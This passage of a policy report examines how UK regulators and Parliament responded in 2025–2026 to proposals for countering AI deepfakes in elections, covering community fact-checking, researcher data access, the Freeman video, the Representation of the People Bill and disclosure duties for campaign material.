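A newspaper that reports the Ellis video as a fake may also introduce it to thousands of new viewers. Partly because of the spread of the altered Secret Service image, CETaS asked the Independent Press Standards Organisation to add advice on viral disinformation to its guidance on reporting major incidents, drawing on the experience of journalists and fact-checkers. Editors might, for example, avoid linking to the harmful content. The government's *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials* similarly advises anyone who has to respond officially to avoid referencing the disinformation. Reporters can't easily correct a claim without describing it, so leaving out the link and the most striking image seems a reasonable compromise. The guidance wouldn't bind influencers such as Elon Musk, whose repost spread the Harris parody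 more than any newspaper did.

For the most serious cases, CETaS proposed a committee of senior officials with the power and responsibility to warn the public, modelled on Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol. According to Full Fact's briefing on crisis protocols, a panel of senior Canadian civil servants judges whether an incident puts a fair vote at risk. The panel can notify the public only if the incident meets a high threshold, and the criteria are published in advance.

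An official warning can influence a vote. If officials announced two days before polling that a video of Ellis was fake, her supporters might rally and her rivals might accuse the government of taking sides. Even an honest committee would face suspicion, because the incumbent government is contesting the election. CETaS proposed a high threshold for warnings, which would reduce the risk of interference but leave the committee with no role in nearly all the cases in CETaS's reports.

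DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) describes a video that gained traction the day before Canada's 2025 election. The video altered a real address by Prime Minister Mark Carney so that he seemed to announce a plan to phase out older vehicles. A false policy announcement seen by millions is serious, but it doesn't stop a country from holding a fair election. Phoebe Arnold, Full Fact's policy lead, told the housing committee in May 2026 that Canada had, as far as Arnold knew, never used its protocol, but Arnold still thought having one helped public trust.

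The Ellis video would fall well below any such threshold, but a fake announcement that the election had been called off, shared across the country on polling day, might meet it. That is a narrow use, but a prearranged procedure would be valuable because officials would have no time to argue about who should speak. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports that in February 2026 CETaS asked for a wider AI crisis response strategy that would also cover events such as terror attacks.

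Ordinary users are more likely to deal with a fake like the Ellis video. Professional fact-checkers can't keep up with the volume of false content, so CETaS recommended making community fact-checking tools readily available online. On X, for example, users can propose a note correcting a post, and the platform displays it if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful.

Gilbert + Tobin cite an unnamed study in which decentralised fact-checking reduced misinformation by 62%. The figure matches one in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200,000 posts on X and estimated that visible notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The paper also warns that notes may arrive too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

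The 62% reduction applies only to shares made after a note appears, so if 70% of a post's shares came before its note, the total would fall by only about 19%. Notes may also lead people to withdraw false posts. Indicator's *Faked Up 11* reports that users later deleted 35 of 83 posts with visible notes, though some would probably have done so anyway. A fake about a local candidate would be harder for notes to counter, since few raters would know anything about Ellis or the hospital.

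Notes on public posts also don't help with private messages. Stockwell gave the housing committee an example from Taiwan, where the LINE app added a chatbot that people can send material they doubt. After AI and human reviewers check the material, the chatbot offers a range of sources and lets users judge for themselves. This means the platform doesn't have to decide what is true, but the chatbot only helps people who are already suspicious.

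### Empowering society

Researchers needed data from X to study who spread the Ellis video and whether it reached undecided voters. CETaS wanted a law requiring platforms to give trusted British academics, research bodies and civil society groups access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns. Platforms had been reducing such access. Spring told the housing committee that Facebook had bought CrowdTangle, an effective tool for seeing what people were sharing, and then shut it down.

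This is probably the most valuable recommendation in the report, because it would help test the others. Researchers could measure whether labels, notes or press guidance reduced the spread of a fake. But the wording in Stockwell's article is too narrow, since it covers "identified" campaigns. Researchers can't find fakes that nobody noticed if they only receive data on known cases. A random sample of public posts would be more useful for that.

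Ellis would also have trouble finding a regulator to complain to, because neither the Electoral Commission nor Ofcom polices lawful falsehoods in campaigns. Stockwell questioned whether either has the enforcement powers, resources and strategies to deal with a serious AI threat. CETaS asked the AI Central Risk Function, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to work with both regulators to find gaps in their powers and remits. Parliament would probably have to legislate to fill any gaps, though the review itself would need no new law.

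Finally, CETaS wanted compulsory digital literacy and critical thinking programmes in primary and secondary schools, following Finland's example, with voluntary materials for adults. According to Carter's *Researchers Urge for Safeguards Against Future AI Election Threats*, lessons would cover deepfakes, how to verify content and how AI algorithms work. The argument for making the programmes compulsory is that surveys found very few people had used the existing resources. Children also encounter deepfakes early. In a poll for Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences*, half of respondents aged 8 to 15 believed they had seen one in the previous six months, compared with 43% of those aged 16 and over.

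School lessons would not help most voters in Ellis's constituency, and would take years to reach much of the electorate. CETaS described such programmes only as showing "promise". Pupils who learn mainly that any video might be fake could also start dismissing real ones, like the users who dismissed Biden's real address as AI. Teaching pupils to find a clip's original source would help them reject the Ellis video without making them doubt everything else.

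## What UK regulators and Parliament did with the proposals, 2025 to 2026

By early December 2026, two years after CETaS's last report on the 2024 elections, Parliament had not changed election law to deal with deepfakes. The bill most likely to do so, the Representation of the People Bill, was in the House of Lords, where ministers had just refused to ban deepfakes of politicians. CETaS was wary of broad bans and had asked for more modest changes. MPs and regulators supported some of these, but they had not become law.

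### Evidence and inquiries in 2025

On 24 January 2025, Stockwell submitted evidence to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, a group of MPs reviewing the 2024 general election. Stockwell repeated three requests from the November report: a Ministry of Justice review of electoral law, a check for gaps in the powers of Ofcom and the Electoral Commission, and provenance records in edited campaign adverts. Stockwell also warned that people could use fake recordings of candidates or officials to announce false polling station closures, perhaps to try to swing a marginal seat.

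Four days later, the Electoral Commission suggested to another committee that platforms should require labels on AI-modified content during election periods. In April it told the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs examining the security of MPs, candidates and elections, that the false-statement offence should expressly cover digitally manipulated statements. According to Full Fact, the Conference then recommended a review of how to make the offence more enforceable and keep it up to date with technology. It also wanted the government to consider extending the offence beyond statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, partly for safety, since many cases of abuse start with disinformation about the victim.

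The Commission's change would settle whether a fabricated recording counts as a "statement". A court might well decide that it does, because anyone who publishes a fake clip as genuine is in effect claiming that the candidate said those words. But Full Fact's *Second reading briefing* describes the point as unclear, and police and platforms have to decide during a campaign, long before a court rules. The Conference's extension could also cover a fake about a candidate's policies, which the Commission's wording would leave lawful.

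It is hard to show that CETaS caused any of this. BCS, the professional body for IT, did cite CETaS's counts of viral cases in the UK, EU and French elections in its evidence to the Conference. But those counts accompanied a finding of no meaningful effect on results, so they gave little support for a new offence. Others had also reached similar conclusions earlier. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy wrote to Rishi Sunak on 23 May 2024, six days before CETaS's first paper, asking any future government to consider making harmful political deepfakes illegal.

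Two more committees reported in July 2025. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the Online Safety Act could not keep the public safe from misinformation because it was not designed to. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which had received Stockwell's evidence, found that electoral law and policy "has struggled to keep pace" with the problem. Stockwell had made a similar argument, but the view was common by then.

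The government published its own plans for elections on 17 July, five days before the second of these reports. In them it acknowledged that misinformation was threatening British democracy, and a few days later Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told MPs that he was "very worried" about future elections. The plans included a new code of conduct to reassure the public that campaigns were not trying to mislead them, and a rule requiring campaign material to name the party behind it. The code resembled the voluntary ground rules for parties that CETaS had proposed in May 2024. Neither the code nor the rule was in the Bill when ministers introduced it in 2026.

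### Changes outside election law

Ministers moved faster on deepfake pornography, which CETaS had identified as a threat to women's willingness to stand for office. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent. A minister said in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* that the government had planned to create the offence in a later crime bill but brought it forward after talks with peers and others. The offence deals with one of the clearest harms in the reports, but it would be wrong to present it as a response to CETaS, because it fulfilled a manifesto commitment and protects everyone.

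The same Act gave ministers a power to make platforms share information with independent online safety researchers. Ofcom set out options for such access in July 2025, including clearer guidance on existing law and an independent body to manage requests. This power is the nearest the UK has come to the data access law that CETaS wanted, but researchers gain nothing from it until ministers make regulations under it. Unless those regulations define online safety research broadly enough to include lawful political falsehoods, people studying election deepfakes might not qualify.

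CETaS had called for compulsory media literacy programmes in schools. In November 2025, in response to the Curriculum and Assessment Review, the government said it would make citizenship, including media literacy, compulsory in English primary schools. Teaching is due to start in 2028, so most of the pupils will not vote until the late 2030s. The change will do little for the 16- and 17-year-olds whom the government wants to give the vote much sooner. In research by Full Fact and the charity Internet Matters, only half of 13- to 17-year-olds were confident that they could tell true political information from false.

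Ofcom gained less authority over disinformation than CETaS had hoped. The Online Safety Act required it to set up an advisory committee on the subject, which is much weaker than the code of conduct CETaS proposed in its November report. The Electoral Commission made more practical progress on detection, with a pilot during the May 2026 elections.

The EU has gone further on these points, at least on paper. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess foreseeable harm to "civic discourse and electoral processes" and take reasonable and effective steps to reduce it. In March 2024 guidelines, the European Commission suggested measures such as changing how platforms recommend posts. The duty therefore covers the effects of lawful content, which the British Act mostly does not cover.

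The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request internal data from these platforms to study such risks. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The EU's AI Act is due to require disclosure of deepfakes from August 2026, with lighter requirements for satire and art. This duty does not cover people who make fakes for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so many of the people behind the UK's viral cases in 2024 might not have had to disclose them even under EU law.

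### The Freeman video

In October 2025, a fake video spread that appeared to show the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing his defection to Reform UK. Freeman reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime, according to Mortimer's *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (2026).

The decision is unsurprising under existing law. The false-statement offence protects candidates, and Freeman was a sitting MP with the next general election probably years away. The Online Safety Act's false communications offence requires intent to cause psychological or physical harm, which is hard to prove against someone who may only have wanted to embarrass a politician or attract views. The foreign interference offence requires a link to a foreign power. Freeman could have sued for defamation, but Mortimer points out that such cases are expensive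 and the defendants are often anonymous.

Most of the proposed reforms would not have helped Freeman either. The Electoral Commission wanted Parliament to add AI-generated content to the false-statement offence, but the offence would still not have covered the video, because Freeman was not a candidate. Extending the offence to policy claims would have failed for the same reason. This is a good argument for the broader review that CETaS requested, since amending one offence would not have addressed the best-known British case of 2025.

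Freeman's own solution, in an article for PoliticsHome, was a "fundamental right to identity protection in the digital age". This right would apply all year round and to everyone, not only people in politics. It would need exceptions for satire and journalism, and a victim would still have to find the person responsible.

It would also miss fakes that don't impersonate anyone. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections* describes AI-generated videos claiming that the UK would adopt a 32-hour working week and that people who left the country more than three times a year would face extra tax checks. Such videos could damage a government's reputation without containing a false statement about any candidate.

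### The Representation of the People Bill

The Bill that ministers introduced in February 2026 was mainly about other matters. Its long title (UK Parliament, *Representation of People Bill*, 2026) lists votes for 16- and 17-year-olds first, followed by voter registration, the conduct of elections, donations and spending. It also covers "information to be included in electronic campaigning material", which means digital imprints. Full Fact (2026) said the Bill went some way towards extending the imprint rules and strengthening the Electoral Commission's enforcement powers, but not far enough.

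Full Fact wanted seven additions:

- wider duties on platforms under the Online Safety Act
- rules on political deepfakes
- a public library of political adverts
- regulation of misleading political adverts
- a transparent system for handling serious information incidents during elections
- stronger investigative powers for the Electoral Commission
- a duty on platforms to support media literacy.

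Several of these overlap with CETaS's November list, but Full Fact relied more on legal duties, especially for platforms. For example, it wanted the false-statement offence and the offence of undue influence (which includes forcing someone to vote a particular way) to become priority offences under the Online Safety Act. Platforms would then have to assess the risk that people use their services to commit these offences, and take proportionate steps to reduce it. But a platform would have to guess within hours whether a post was a false statement about a candidate's personal conduct, a question election courts have considered at length. A cautious company might remove legitimate attacks on candidates as well as fakes.

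MPs from several parties supported some action at the second reading on 2 March. Freeman spoke about the fake video and the gaps it had exposed, according to Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill*. Zöe Franklin, a Liberal Democrat member of the Speaker's Conference, welcomed the inclusion of the Conference's recommendations but wanted the false-statement offence to "explicitly criminalise the use of AI and deepfakes". James Cleverly, for the Conservatives, supported "sensible, proportionate measures" to label AI-generated political material, according to Hansard's *Examination of Witnesses*. The Labour MP Emily Darlington proposed two amendments on the issue.

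The Bill did more about the abuse of candidates than about the falsehoods that can provoke it. In committee in April, the minister Samantha Dixon explained clauses that would let courts pass heavier sentences for intimidation motivated by hostility to candidates, campaigners or election staff. The clauses would also extend to staff an existing protection that bars offenders from standing for office for five years. They could be used to punish someone who threatened a candidate after seeing a deepfake, but not the person who made the deepfake.

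Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) also shows that some of CETaS's earlier ideas survived outside the Bill. Dixon said the government was working with the Electoral Commission and the Speaker's Conference on an updated code of conduct for campaigning. The Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit was now permanent and led preparations before each election. Officials had held webinars for returning officers on physical, cyber and information threats, though these are less demanding than the deepfake exercises CETaS had wanted the Unit to run in 2024.

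The same committee added a clause to abolish ministers' power to set a strategy and policy statement for the Electoral Commission. The clause was unrelated to AI, but if the Commission ever gains powers over misleading campaign material, voters will need to believe that the governing party cannot steer its decisions.

The Commons passed the Bill on 2 September, the date of the final debate cited in Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities*. It is unclear whether MPs voted on the deepfake and labelling amendments that day, but the Commons evidently had not added a ban, because peers were still asking for one in November.

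Political money received much more attention. In the spring, an independent review by Philip Rycroft recommended a moratorium on cryptocurrency donations. Hansard records that by September the minister Florence Eshalomi was moving a government clause to stop parties from accepting them. Picton and Hawley (2026), in *Loose ends*, counted almost 300 government amendments by late November, many of them highly technical changes to political finance rules. The Electoral Commission had asked for its change to the false-statement offence nearly a year before Rycroft reported. A lack of parliamentary time is therefore a poor explanation for the absence of rules on deepfakes.

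The Lords debated deepfakes on 30 November. Ayesha Hazarika, a Labour peer, cited the Freeman video and the fake withdrawal of Catherine Connolly in Ireland, and several peers called for a ban on AI-generated video or audio of politicians and candidates. The government refused, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell whether content was AI-generated, according to Mortimer. Peers could still amend the Bill, which was in committee.

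### Would a duty to disclose edits face the same problem?

The government's objection is strongest against a ban that platforms would enforce automatically. Detectors raise so many false alarms at that scale that platforms would remove real footage of politicians during a campaign.

It is weaker against a criminal offence. Courts can decide whether a recording is false without software, by hearing from the person it depicts, comparing it with the original footage and examining the suspect's devices. Freeman knew without a detector that the defection was invented. Prosecutors would find it harder to identify an anonymous uploader, as they would with any kind of fake.

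A disclosure duty depends even less on detection, because campaigners know whether they have altered their own adverts. Under Full Fact's version, any campaign material that manipulates the voice or image of a political figure would carry a clear marker stating who promoted it, on whose behalf, and that it had been digitally altered. Campaigners who omitted the marker would face civil sanctions.

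If a party published a video in which an opponent seemed to promise a tax rise, and the opponent complained, the Electoral Commission could ask the party for the source footage and editing files, and question the agency that made the advert. A detector might help the regulator decide which adverts to examine, but it would not have to rely on the detector's result. Some parties would hide their edits and escape notice. Some campaigners who omit digital imprints also escape notice, but Parliament still made imprints compulsory and is now extending the requirement.

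A labelling duty would also preserve legitimate uses. Stockwell told MPs that generative AI could help parties with little money produce tailored adverts. A ban on all AI-generated footage of politicians could prevent some of these adverts.

So the detection problem is not a good reason to reject disclosure, though there are better ones. It is hard to define which adverts need a label, and CETaS's proposal would cover almost any edited advert. Full Fact's focus on the voices and images of political figures is more practical, but Parliament would still have to decide whether cropping or brightening a photo counts as manipulation. Voters who came to expect labels might also trust unlabelled fakes more.

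The larger limitation is that members of the public made most of the misleading AI content that went viral in the UK in 2024, and a duty on campaigners would not apply to most of them. The duty would restrain parties, which matters because they can afford to show an advert to millions of people, but it would probably have done nothing about the Freeman video.

### From elections to crises

In February 2026, before MPs debated the Bill, CETaS proposed an AI crisis response strategy that would cover events such as terror attacks. Its 2024 reports had focused on elections.

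The change affects how a response would have to work, because officials know the date of a general election weeks in advance but get no notice of a terror attack. In its May 2024 timeline, CETaS could match each threat to a stage of the campaign. After an attack, false claims may spread before the police have confirmed basic facts. False rumours about the attacker's identity circulated within hours of the Southport stabbings in July 2024, and riots followed within days. People can spread such rumours without AI, but a convincing fake video of the suspect or the police could make them harder to correct.

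The conflict of interest that makes official warnings suspect during an election is weaker after an attack, and silence may do more harm because people could be hurt that night. The high threshold that CETaS proposed in 2024 therefore suits an election better than a riot. But ministers still have reputations to protect in a crisis, particularly if the police or security services made mistakes, so the public would need some assurance that officials were correcting falsehoods rather than suppressing criticism.
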